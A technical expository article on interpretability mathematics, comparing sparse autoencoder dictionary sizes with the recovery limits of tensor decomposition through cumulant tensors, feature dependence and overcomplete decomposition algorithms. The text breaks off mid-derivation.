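# Sparse autoencoder dictionary sizes compared with the rank limits of tensor decomposition

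## Sparse autoencoders, moment tensors and the sizes being compared

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks each activation vector into a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Tensor decomposition, an older technique from applied mathematics, takes a multi-dimensional array of numbers, often averages computed from data, and recovers the directions that generated it.

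Sparse autoencoders and tensor decomposition can both look for more directions than the space has dimensions. Theorems describe how many directions tensor decomposition can recover before the task becomes impractical or impossible. Few such theorems exist for sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries have grown to tens of millions of directions. Comparing these dictionary sizes with the limits for tensor decomposition is natural but easy to get wrong.

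### The residual stream and its features

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it holds a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains the name by the fact that each layer adds its output to the vector and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. After any layer, the vector therefore equals the input embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks so far, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The residual stream width, d, is 768 in GPT-2 small, the example in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), and several thousand in larger models.

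A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the model is supposed to represent by a direction in this d-dimensional space. If this idea holds, the projection of an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the property is present, and adding the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. The residual stream has no preferred coordinates, so a feature's direction can point anywhere. Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation. Linear probes and steering experiments support it for many concepts, but others do not fit, such as days of the week, which appear to lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace that no single direction can capture.

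A model can hold more features than it has dimensions because a d-dimensional space, which has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. These features can interfere with each other, since reading off one also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. The interference can be small if few features are active at once.

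*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three unit directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, and features that take only nonnegative values. When one feature is active with value t, projecting onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers all three feature values exactly, so three features fit into two dimensions. When two features are active with equal value, each is recovered at half its true value. When all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector, the same as when no feature is active. The scheme works to the extent that features are rarely active together.

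Superposition, the idea that language models do this on a large scale, is still a hypothesis. It was first suggested by neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise when there is no shortage of dimensions.

### The sparse linear model and the autoencoder

Put together, these ideas give a simple model of an activation vector h:

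h ≈ z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + … + z_m w_m

Each w_i is a fixed direction in the d-dimensional space, and each z_i is a coefficient that changes from token to token. Only a few of the z_i are nonzero on any one token, and s is the average number that are. A set of m directions is overcomplete if m is greater than d. Standard tools such as principal component analysis and independent component analysis return at most d directions, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find overcomplete sets.

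A sparse autoencoder estimates the coefficients and the directions together. Hats mark its estimates:

ẑ = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec ẑ + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix with m rows, adds a learned offset, and applies a function σ that sets many entries to zero; in the original design σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the m entries of ẑ is a latent. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Those columns are the learned directions ŵ_i, one per latent. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to reduce the average over tokens of

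‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|ẑ_1| + … + |ẑ_m|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets their relative weight. Penalising the number of active latents directly would be preferable, but that count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. With the sum of absolute values, training can lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every ẑ_i and lengthening every ŵ_i to match. The usual remedy is to hold the columns at unit length. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its column. More recent designs do penalise the count. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each latent its own threshold,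 which is learned using an approximate gradient.

Here m stands for both the number of features in the model of activations, which is unknown, and the autoencoder's dictionary size, which the researcher chooses before training. A latent may match a feature, part of a feature, or nothing in particular. As Shi and colleagues put it, a wider dictionary supplies more candidate directions but does not establish that they are the model's features.

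### From a matrix to a three-way array

The tensor side of the comparison starts from averages. Janzamin, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*, introduce it with exam scores. Make a table with a row for each student and a column for each test, and suppose that only two abilities matter, verbal and quantitative. A student's score on a test is then

(student's verbal strength × test's verbal demand) + (student's quantitative strength × test's quantitative demand)

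The values of each product for all students and tests form a table equal to one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers. Such a table is a rank-1 matrix. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-1 matrices that add up to it, so the score table has rank 2.

Knowing the rank does not reveal who is best at quantitative work. Collect the students' strengths in a matrix U and the tests' demands in a matrix V, so that the table is UVᵀ. For any rotation R, which satisfies RRᵀ = I,

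UVᵀ = (UR)(VR)ᵀ

The columns of UR represent different strengths from the columns of U but fit the scores equally well, so measuring the scores more carefully cannot remove the ambiguity.

Suppose every test now has a written and an oral part. Stacking the two tables of scores gives a three-way array, or third-order tensor. Each ability now has a third list of numbers, its weight in each format, so its contribution to an entry of the array is a product of three numbers instead of two. The array of one ability's contributions is a rank-1 tensor. Tensor rank is the smallest number of rank-1 tensors that add up to a given tensor, and tensor decomposition is the task of finding them. Both tables have to come from the same strengths and demands, with only the weights differing, and under mild conditions only one set of lists fits both. This requires the formats to weight the two abilities in different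 proportions. If the oral scores were just double the written scores, the second table would add no information.

A tensor's decomposition is unique if only one set of rank-1 terms produces the tensor, ignoring the order of the terms and any rescaling of the vectors within a term that leaves their product unchanged. A d × d matrix has rank at most d, but a d × d × d tensor can have a much higher rank, which makes tensors interesting for overcomplete sets of directions.

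For activations, the array to decompose is a moment tensor. An order-q moment tensor contains the averages over tokens of products of q activation coordinates, and has d^q entries. At q = 3, for example, the entry at position (a, b, c) is the average of h_a h_b h_c. At q = 2, the tensor is a matrix, which is the covariance matrix if the data has zero mean.

The link to directions is clearest in an artificial case with exactly one feature active on each token. Every product of coordinates then involves a single direction, and the averages come out as

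second order: c_1 w_1w_1ᵀ + … + c_m w_mw_mᵀ

third order: c′_1 w_1⊗w_1⊗w_1 + … + c′_m w_m⊗w_m⊗w_m

where c_i is the average of z_i², c′_i is the average of z_i³, and w⊗w⊗w denotes the array whose (a, b, c) entry is w_a w_b w_c. Each feature contributes one rank-1 term built from a single direction. Real activations have many features active at once, which adds cross terms.

The second-order average has the same ambiguity as the exam table. If A is the matrix whose columns are the vectors √c_i w_i, the average is AAᵀ, and (AR)(AR)ᵀ equals it for every rotation R. When the three directions at 120 degrees are active equally often and equally strongly, their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. Rotating all three by the same angle leaves this matrix unchanged, and two perpendicular directions of suitable strength also produce it, so the covariance does not determine the directions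 or how many there are.

Third-order averages avoid this problem because cubes, unlike squares, do not add up to a constant under rotation. For two perpendicular unit directions of equal weight, the second-order average along a line at angle θ to the first is proportional to cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1 at every angle. The third-order average is proportional to cos³θ + sin³θ, which is 1 along either true direction and about 0.71 halfway between them, so its peaks identify the directions.

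The best-known guarantee that the decomposition is unique, which the statistician Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s, covers only a limited number of directions. For a third-order tensor whose terms are each built from a single direction, it requires 3r ≥ 2m + 2, where m is the number of directions and r is the largest number such that every r of them are linearly independent. Generic directions, meaning all choices except a set of measure zero, have r equal to the smaller of m and d, so the guarantee covers up to m = 1.5d − 1 directions. That is two directions in the plane, too few for the triangle, and 6,143 at d = 4,096.

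### One case with numbers

Other results cover many more directions when the directions are random. *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) summarises the known results for third-order tensors whose directions are drawn independently and uniformly from the sphere. The decomposition is unique up to about d² directions, but the polynomial-time algorithms the paper lists succeed only below about d^{3/2}. Between these limits, recovery is possible in principle, but no known efficient method achieves it.

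For d = 4,096, d^{3/2} is 262,144 and d² is 16,777,216. Published dictionaries range from tens of thousands of latents, such as the 16K and 65K dictionaries that He and colleagues trained on a small open model, to the 33,554,432 latents of Templeton and colleagues. At this width, the smaller dictionaries fall below both thresholds, while the largest is 128 times d^{3/2} and twice d².

These figures are too imprecise to show that the largest dictionary contains more directions than anyone could recover. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, so 4,096 is only an illustration. At a width of 8,192, the same dictionary would be half of d² rather than twice d². The thresholds also describe only growth rates, omitting constant factors in one case and powers of log d in the other, so a factor of two either way means little.

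A fair comparison needs several checks, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. Whether some average of the activations yields a tensor to which each feature contributes one rank-1 term, given that hundreds of latents can be active on a single token.
2. Which threshold applies. The answer depends on the order of the tensor, and on whether the question is about uniqueness or about efficient recovery.
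3. Which count to set against it: the dictionary size, the number of latents that still activate after training, or an estimate of the model's features.
4. Whether there are enough activations to estimate the tensor. At d = 4,096 a third-order tensor has 68.7 billion entries, about 11.5 billion of them distinct.
5. Whether the directions are close enough to random for a theorem about random directions to apply.

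Even a comparison that passes all five does not settle what crossing a rank threshold would mean for sparse autoencoders. A rank threshold limits methods whose only input is one fixed moment tensor. Sparse autoencoders are instead trained on individual activations. The loss compares ĥ with h for each activation and penalises the latents active on that token, so training uses information that averaging into a third-order tensor discards. A dictionary with more than d² latents therefore contradicts none of these theorems.

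## Building a tensor whose rank counts the features

When several features are active on the same token, the moment tensor no longer splits into one term per feature, because products of coordinates mix the features' directions. If the features activate independently, a correction to the moments removes this mixing completely and produces the cumulant tensor.

### The cumulant identity

For a vector t of d numbers, define

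K(t) = log E[exp(t·h)]

where E is the average over tokens and t·h is the dot product. The order-q cumulant tensor of h, written κ_q(h), holds all the q-th partial derivatives of K at t = 0. The same recipe applied to a single random number z gives a single number, κ_q(z). The low orders are familiar. As Tang, Han and Zhang (2026) set out in *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference*, κ_1 is the mean, κ_2 is the covariance matrix, and κ_3 is the third-order moment tensor of the data after subtracting the mean.

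Now let h = z_1 w_1 + … + z_m w_m with independent z_i. The exponential of a sum is a product, the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and the logarithm turns that product back into a sum:

K(t) = K_1(t·w_1) + … + K_m(t·w_m), with K_i(x) = log E[exp(x z_i)]

Differentiating K_i(t·w_i) by the a-th coordinate of t brings out a factor equal to the a-th coordinate of w_i. After q derivatives there are q such factors, multiplied by the q-th derivative of K_i at zero, which is κ_q(z_i). Therefore

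κ_q(h) = κ_q(z_1) w_1^{⊗q} + … + κ_q(z_m) w_m^{⊗q}

where w^{⊗q} is w repeated q times, so that w^{⊗3} = w⊗w⊗w. Nothing in the argument requires m to be at most d. Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2018), in *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods*, use the fourth-order version for exactly this overcomplete case.

The tensor is a sum of m single-direction terms, one per feature, so its rank is at most m. The rank is lower than m if any feature has κ_q(z_i) = 0, because that feature's term is zero. It may also be lower if m is too large for the width, because a shorter sum may then produce the same tensor.

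### How much a rare feature contributes

Take a feature that fires with probability p = s/m and has strength 1 whenever it fires. Its mean is p, so after centring it equals 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p. Then

κ_3(z) = p(1 − p)³ − (1 − p)p³ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

For small p, the weight is almost exactly p. With a million features and 100 active per token, p is 0.0001 and the weight is 0.00009997. Anandkumar and colleagues note the same factor s/m at fourth order.

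So a rare feature's weight in the tensor is roughly proportional to how often it fires. A feature present on one token in a hundred has weight 0.0097, and one present on a token in a million has weight 0.000001, nearly ten thousand times smaller. Greater strength can offset rarity because κ_3 scales with the cube of a feature's strength, so a feature that fires a tenth as often needs to be only about 2.15 times as strong to keep the same weight. An on/off feature that fires on exactly half of all tokens has κ_3 = 0, so it is absent from the third-order tensor but present in the fourth-order one.

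### Why not raw moments

Raw moments contain every combination of features, including combinations that co-occur purely by chance. For on/off features at the rates above, the raw third moment has these coefficients:

- terms with one feature in all three positions add up to s, or 100;
- terms with two different features add up to about 3s², or 30,000;
- terms with three different features add up to about s³, or 1,000,000.

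These sums of coefficients differ from the sizes of the tensors because terms in different directions partly cancel. Still, the part worth decomposing is about one ten-thousandth of the total.

At third order, subtracting the mean activation is enough to remove the unwanted terms. At fourth order it is not. Two independent centred features still have a nonzero average of z_i²z_j², equal to the product of their variances. The cumulant therefore subtracts three products of covariances from each entry of the centred fourth moment:

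E[h_a h_b h_c h_e] − E[h_a h_b]E[h_c h_e] − E[h_a h_c]E[h_b h_e] − E[h_a h_e]E[h_b h_c]

A second advantage of cumulants is that Gaussian noise independent of the features doesn't affect those of order three or higher, whatever the noise's covariance. Noise with mean μ and covariance Σ adds t·μ + ½ tᵀΣt to K(t). This term is quadratic in t, so its third and higher derivatives are zero. The noise still makes the tensor harder to estimate from a finite sample. Any feature whose coefficient is Gaussian also disappears from these cumulants. Whatever part of an activation the sparse linear model fails to describe disappears only if it is Gaussian too, and there is no reason to assume that it is.

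### Two directions, then three, in the plane

A symmetric third-order tensor in two dimensions has four distinct entries: T_111, T_112, T_122 and T_222. Put two independent features of equal weight at 0 and 60 degrees, so that w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (1/2, √3/2). Dividing out the common weight leaves

T_111 = 9/8, T_112 = √3/8, T_122 = 3/8, T_222 = 3√3/8

To get the directions back, look for three numbers α, β and γ that satisfy

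αT_111 + βT_112 + γT_122 = 0

αT_112 + βT_122 + γT_222 = 0

Substituting the two-term sum for T shows that both equations hold exactly when αx² + βxy + γy² is zero at both true directions (x, y). The solution, up to scale, is α = 0, β = −√3, γ = 1. Setting y² − √3xy = 0 gives y = 0 or y = √3x, which are the lines at 0 and 60 degrees. With the directions known, solving the four entries for the weights gives 1 for each, so the four entries determine all four unknowns (two angles and two weights).

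The triangle, with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, has six unknowns. Its tensor still supplies four numbers:

T_111 = 3/4, T_112 = 0, T_122 = −3/4, T_222 = 0

Directions at 0, 135 and 225 degrees, with weights 1.5, 1.06 and 1.06, produce the same four numbers, and so do infinitely many other triples. More data would not help determine which triple is the true one. The rank is still correct, even though the directions are undetermined. The two equations above now give x² + y² = 0, which no real direction satisfies, so reproducing this tensor takes three terms. A fifth-order tensor in the plane has six distinct entries, and the triangle can be recovered from them.

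### When features fire together

All of this rests on independence. Without it, the third-order cumulant is

κ_3(h) = Σ κ(z_i, z_j, z_k) w_i⊗w_j⊗w_k, summed over all i, j and k

where κ(z_i, z_j, z_k) is the average product of the three centred coefficients. Independence makes this zero unless i = j = k. The converse holds as well. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, give the precise version: if the mixed terms vanish at every order, then, under a mild condition on the tails, the coefficients are independent. Any dependence between features therefore appears as cross terms at some order.

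Features of text seem strongly dependent on one another. For example, "golden retriever" implies "dog", which implies "animal". *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data, models this dependence by arranging features in trees and setting a child's coefficient to zero whenever its parent is inactive.

In one such pair, the parent has direction u and fires on 1% of tokens. The child has direction v and fires on 20% of the parent's tokens and nowhere else. Both have strength 1.

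| Term | Coefficient | Arrangements | Coefficient if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| parent in all three positions | 0.0097 | 1 | 0.0097 |
| child in all three positions | 0.0020 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| parent twice, child once | 0.0019 | 3 | 0 |
| parent once, child twice | 0.0020 | 3 | 0 |

The cross terms carry as much total weight as the two wanted terms. They also combine into something simple. With p for the parent's rate and r for the child's rate given the parent, and leaving out terms of order p²,

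κ_3(h) ≈ p(1 − r) u^{⊗3} + pr (u + v)^{⊗3}

This sum still has two terms, but they are now in u and u + v, so a perfect decomposition returns those directions instead of u and v. If u and v are perpendicular and of equal length, u + v is 45 degrees away from the child's direction.

For a small cluster of rare features, the formula gives a third-order cumulant with roughly one term per firing pattern. Each term is built from the sum of the active directions and weighted by how often the pattern occurs. The parent fires alone on 0.8% of tokens and with the child on 0.2%, so there are two patterns.

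Adding a second child makes the rank exceed the number of features. If the second child has direction v′ and fires independently of the first within the parent's tokens, the three features produce four patterns: u, u + v, u + v′ and u + v + v′. When the three feature directions are linearly independent, the tensor has rank four. Three terms are not enough because the Aronhold invariant, a classical polynomial in the entries of a symmetric 3 × 3 × 3 tensor, is zero for every sum of three single-direction terms but nonzero for this tensor. The rank can also be lower than the number of features. Two features that always fire together, as perfect synonyms would, contribute only the single term p(u + v)^{⊗3}.

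Topics produce cross terms on a larger scale. Suppose a topic is present on a small fraction t of tokens, and 50 features fire only when it is present, each independently with probability 0.1. The same-feature coefficients then add up to about 5t and the cross coefficients to about 191t.

Sparse autoencoders also have trouble separating a parent feature from its child. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained one with four latents on four artificial features. It recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently. When one feature (the child) fired only alongside another (the parent), the child's latent came to include the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stopped firing on tokens where the child was present. The autoencoder in effect learned u and u + v instead of u and v, which is the same error the tensor decomposition makes.

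### Evidence about dependence in language data

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) measures correlations in data where the features are known. It takes the 10,000 most frequent words of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding stop-words, and records which of them appear in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Neighbouring months are correlated in a cycle, seasonal words such as "Christmas" correlate with their months, and a modest number of shared patterns accounts for much of the covariance among all the words. This is only indirect evidence about a language model's features on single tokens, and blocks this long will show more co-occurrence than single tokens do. But many features that sparse autoencoders find track similar words and subjects, so it would be surprising if they fired independently.

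The nearest measurement for an actual language model is of latents. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model with width 1,280. The autoencoder had 20,480 latents, 64 of them active on an average token. He computed the phi coefficient for all of the roughly 209 million pairs of latents over 35 million tokens. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables, zero if they are independent and one if they always fire together. Its mean absolute value was 0.00227.

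Phi translates directly into cross terms. For on/off features,

κ(z_i, z_i, z_j) = (1 − 2p_i) cov(z_i, z_j)

so for two features that fire equally often, phi is exactly the ratio of this cross coefficient to the feature's own weight. A ratio of 0.00227 sounds negligible, but each latent has 20,479 partners. If all fired equally often, the absolute ratios would add up to about 46 times the latent's own weight. Positive and negative terms offset each other to some extent, and the directions differ, so the real disturbance may be much smaller than that.

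The mean of 0.00227 is also not small for latents this rare. The average latent fires on 0.31% of tokens, and two latents at that rate that never fire together have a phi of −0.0031. So the average pair is about as far from independence as a pair that almost never fires together. It is unclear how much of this dependence comes from the model's features, since latents can split or blend features. Levinson's proposed training penalty against blended latents lowered the mean by 7.5%.

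Normalising the activations can itself make feature coefficients dependent. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran independent component analysis, which searches for directions along which the data look least Gaussian, on a million activations from each layer of three language models. A few tokens with very large activation norms destabilise the fit. The problem is severe in a third-order average, where a token with ten times the usual norm counts a thousand times as much. Dividing every activation by its length raised the number of GPT-2 Small layers that met the strict convergence test from 2 to 8 out of 12. However, the division scales all the coefficients on a token by one number that depends on every active feature, so coefficients that were independent become dependent. The paper also offers some encouragement for the tensor approach. Activations were much less Gaussian along the directions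 that public sparse autoencoders had learned than along random directions, so higher-order statistics do contain some information about the learned directions.

### Repairing the tensor

One remedy is to condition on the cause of the dependence. If we keep only the tokens on which the parent fires, the parent's coefficient is constant and so affects no cumulant beyond the mean. The child then contributes r(1 − r)(1 − 2r) v^{⊗3} in its correct direction. With r = 0.2, the weight is 0.096, compared with 0.002 in the full data. Conditioning on a topic works the same way.

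Conditioning requires knowing the parent or the topic first, and in this example it discards 99% of the tokens. Some conditions also make independent features dependent. For example, if we keep only the tokens on which at least one of two independent features fires, the absence of one guarantees the presence of the other.

A different approach assumes independence between groups of features rather than between single features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes a version of superposition in which multidimensional features are independent of one another. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) assumes groups whose members exclude one another while different groups are independent. The cumulant identity can be derived in the same way with groups in place of features, and the tensor becomes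 a sum of blocks, one per group, each confined to the span of that group's directions. Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, study when such a partition still determines the directions. In this case, the tensor most naturally counts groups. Exclusion within a group does far less harm than co-firing. Two features that each fire on 1% of tokens and never together have a cross coefficient of about −0.0001, a hundredth the size of either feature's own weight.

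Ribot and colleagues looked for the weakest assumption that can replace independence and arrived at pairwise mean independence, which requires that knowing one coefficient never changes the expected value of another. This condition is enough to identify the directions in general, and dropping it for even a single ordered pair makes them unidentifiable from a cumulant tensor of any one order. Coefficients with random signs can satisfy it even if their magnitudes rise and fall together. The condition offers little for on/off features, because the expected value of such a feature is its probability of firing, so the condition reduces to ordinary independence of every pair. The theorem also covers only square mixing, where there are as many directions as dimensions.

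Research on dictionary learning, the general problem of recovering a dictionary from sparse combinations of its columns, does handle overcomplete cases with some dependence. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, scale the coefficients so that E[z_i^q] = 1 for an even order q and make two main assumptions:

- E[z_i^{q/2} z_j^{q/2}] is at most a small number τ for every pair, which limits how strongly features fire together;
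- every mixed moment of order q with an odd power in it, such as E[z_i³z_j] at q = 4, is zero.

Some limit on co-firing is unavoidable. If two features always fire together with independent Gaussian strengths, rotating their two directions within the plane they span leaves the data unchanged, so no method can tell which pair of directions is right.

Under these assumptions, the order-q moment tensor equals the wanted sum plus an error that more data does not shrink. The algorithm tolerates this error instead of removing it. The error is at most τσ^q q^q, where σ is at least m/d. For a dictionary twice the width and q = 4, this bound is at least 4,096τ, while the signal along a true direction is about 1. The algorithm needs a high order q and recovers the directions approximately. The main results concern dictionaries whose size is a constant multiple of the width.

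The assumption about odd powers is the hardest one for language features to satisfy. Subtracting one random activation from another makes each coefficient symmetric around zero, and Barak and colleagues use this step to justify part of the assumption, but it does not remove co-firing. For the parent and child above, the average of (parent)³ × (child) after the subtraction is 0.00396, nearly equal to the child's own fourth moment of 0.00399.

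Anandkumar and colleagues have a simpler algorithm for dependent coefficients, again with m proportional to d and no odd mixed moments. Their condition on co-firing is easy to compare with data. For features that fire at rate p and whose squared coefficients have correlation ρ, it comes to

ρ + (1 − ρ)p ≤ 1/d

up to constants and logarithms. Both the correlation and the firing rate must therefore be below about 1/d. In GPT-2 large 1/d is 0.00078. Levinson's mean absolute phi is about three times that, and the average firing rate of his latents is four times. Unstated constants could absorb factors of this size for a typical pair, but they could not absorb a parent and child with a correlation of 0.45, which is what the pair in the table has.

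## Choosing the threshold: d, d^{3/2} or d^2

Suppose that the features do fire independently and that the cumulant tensor is available exactly, with no sampling error:

T = c_1 w_1^{⊗q} + … + c_m w_m^{⊗q}

The number of directions that can be recovered from such a tensor depends on the order q and on what counts as recovery, because a tensor can have a unique decomposition that no one knows how to compute in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of d. Of the limits quoted earlier for random directions at order three, d^{3/2} is for computing the decomposition and d² is for its uniqueness. Up to d directions, a textbook method is enough.

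### Rank d: simultaneous diagonalization

A third-order tensor is a stack of d matrices. Add them up with random weights g_1, …, g_d. The slice of w⊗w⊗w at position c is w_c times wwᵀ, so the total is

M = c_1(g·w_1) w_1w_1ᵀ + … + c_m(g·w_m) w_mw_mᵀ = W D Wᵀ

where W has the directions as its columns and D is diagonal. A second set of random weights g′ gives M′ = W D′ Wᵀ, with the same W. If there are d linearly independent directions, W is invertible and

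M M′⁻¹ = W D D′⁻¹ W⁻¹

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions. Its eigenvalues are the ratios (g·w_i)/(g′·w_i), which are all different for random weights, so each eigenvector matches a single direction. With fewer than d directions, the same steps work inside the subspace those directions span. With more than d directions, the steps fail because a d × d matrix has at most d linearly independent eigenvectors.

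Kruskal's uniqueness guarantee extends to 1.5d − 1 generic directions, but it came without an efficient algorithm. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm, assuming exact arithmetic, and settles a question open since 1977. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) had already reached almost 2d for generic tensors whose terms each combine three different vectors. Both results improve the threshold by a constant factor. The known algorithms that reach a higher power of d at order three need random directions.

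### One calculation for the other two exponents

The exponents 3/2 and 2 come from the same rough calculation, which singles out one direction, w_1, and treats the rest of the tensor as noise.

Suppose every direction has random entries of +1 or −1, and all the weights are 1. Each entry of w_1^{⊗q} is then 1 or −1. The other m − 1 directions each add a random sign to that entry, and the sum of these signs has variance of about m and a typical size of √m. With 262,144 directions, every entry of the tensor therefore combines a signal of size 1 with noise of typical size 512. Recovery is conceivable only because the tensor has d^q entries and w_1 has d unknown signs.

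Now pretend that the noise is Gaussian and independent from entry to entry. This turns the task into a well-studied problem called tensor PCA, which is to find a unit vector x from

Y = λ x^{⊗q} + Z

where Z has independent standard Gaussian entries and λ is the strength of the signal.

We can see how strong the signal must be for any method to work by giving each unit vector v a score, which is the sum of the entries of Y, each multiplied by the matching product of v's coordinates. The signal adds λ to the true direction's score. The noise adds a standard Gaussian number to the score of any given v, but across all unit vectors the largest of these numbers is around √d. So if λ is well below √d, some false direction scores higher than the true one.

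Efficient methods need a stronger signal. When q is even, a simple method reshapes Y into a square matrix with d^{q/2} rows and takes its leading singular vector. The largest singular value of the noise is about 2d^{q/4}, so λ must be at least comparable to d^{q/4}. According to Wein, the best known polynomial-time algorithms also require λ to be of order d^{q/4} for every q, and there are matching lower bounds for two broad classes of algorithm.

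To apply these limits to the decomposition problem, note that w_1 has length √d, so w_1^{⊗q} equals d^{q/2} x^{⊗q}. Dividing the tensor by √m brings the noise to variance 1 and leaves λ = d^{q/2}/√m. The two conditions become

efficient methods: d^{q/2}/√m > d^{q/4}, so m < d^{q/2}

any method: d^{q/2}/√m > √d, so m < d^{q−1}

The two thresholds are d^{3/2} and d² for tensors of order three, and d² and d³ for order four. At order two both equal d, the largest rank a d × d matrix can have.

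Different things go wrong at the d^{3/2} and d² limits. After the directions w_i are rescaled to unit length, the order-three score of a unit vector v is the sum of (w_i·v)³ over all the directions. At a true direction, the score is 1 plus the contributions of the others, which typically total only about 0.06 when d = 4,096, even with as many as d² directions. The true directions are therefore still peaks, but near d² false peaks of similar height appear elsewhere. Between d^{3/2} and roughly d², the true directions are still the highest peaks, but no one has an efficient way to find them.

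The calculation also handles unequal weights, which matter here because a feature's weight is roughly proportional to how often it fires. For direction i, the efficient condition becomes

(c_1² + … + c_m²)/c_i² < d^{q/2}

For direction i, the quantity on the left acts as the effective number of directions. Suppose half the features have weight 1 and the other half have weight 0.1. For a weak feature, the left side is about 50 times m, so at d = 4,096 the noise hides it once there are more than about 5,200 features in all. The strong features remain detectable up to twice the usual limit. With an exact tensor, an algorithm could recover the strong directions, subtract them, and then look for the weak ones. But any error in the subtraction leaves residue from the strong terms, which can hide the weak ones.

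Fu and Sohn (2026), in *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA*, worked out how extra computation affects the efficient limit in tensor PCA. They measured computation by the degree D of the polynomial that turns the noisy tensor into an estimate, and proved that such polynomials fail if λ is below roughly d^{q/4}/D^{(q−2)/4}. In terms of the number of directions, the efficient limit becomes d^{q/2}·D^{(q−2)/2}. At order three this is d^{3/2}√D, so handling twice as many directions takes four times the degree, and running time tends to grow exponentially with degree. Fu and Sohn proved this only for D up to a small power of d. Extrapolating the formula to D = d gives d^{q−1}, the limit for any method, with a running time exponential in d. A brute-force search over directions would take about as long, so the two limits are consistent.

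This calculation treats the other directions as independent noise, but they are not independent. They consist of about md numbers spread over d^q entries. Wein notes that a simple degree-four polynomial can distinguish a random rank-m tensor from a Gaussian one as long as m is well below d^q, which is far above either threshold. An algorithm could in principle exploit that structure to beat the d^{q/2} limit, so the calculation needs support from both actual algorithms and proofs.

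### Algorithms that reach d^{3/2}

Fourth-order tensors are easier to handle than third-order ones because they can be reshaped into a d² × d² matrix, whose rank can be far above d. Reshaping a third-order tensor gives a d × d² matrix, whose rank is at most d no matter how many directions the tensor is built from.

Ge and Ma (2015), in *Decomposing Overcomplete 3rd Order Tensors using Sum-of-Squares Algorithms*, found a way around this by squaring the score. For unit directions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

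[Σ_i (w_i·v)³]² ≤ Σ_i (w_i·v)⁴ + Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)(w_i·v)²(w_j·v)²

The right side has degree four in v, so it can again be represented by square matrices. For random directions, the matrix for the last sum has norm about m/d^{3/2}, up to logarithmic factors. When m is below d^{3/2}, this norm is negligible, and the inequality certifies that no unit vector scores much above 1. This argument gives the exponent 3/2 in the algorithms without involving Gaussian noise.

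To find the peaks, Ge and Ma used the sum-of-squares method, a family of convex optimization problems. It searches over tables of numbers that satisfy certain conditions met by the moments of a probability distribution on v, rather than over vectors v directly. Their algorithm takes about d^{log d} steps, which is slightly more than polynomial, and finds each direction to within 0.1. Local refinement then improves the accuracy.

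In *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016) reduced the running time to polynomial. They used sum-of-squares optimization to "hallucinate" higher-order moments that the third-order tensor does not contain, then ran simultaneous diagonalization on those moments. This works because products such as w_i⊗w_i have d² entries, so far more than d of them can be linearly independent.

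A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2022) puts the running time of the sum-of-squares algorithm at about (md)^C, with C at least 12. For d = 4,096 and m = d^{3/2}, that is more than 10^108 steps. The paper's own algorithm uses only ordinary linear algebra and takes about d^{6.05} steps, or 7 × 10^21 for the same d, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Training a language model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes a similar amount of arithmetic.

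Their starting point is to multiply two copies of the tensor along one index and reshape the result into the matrix

Σ_{i,j} (w_i·w_j)(w_i⊗w_j)(w_i⊗w_j)ᵀ

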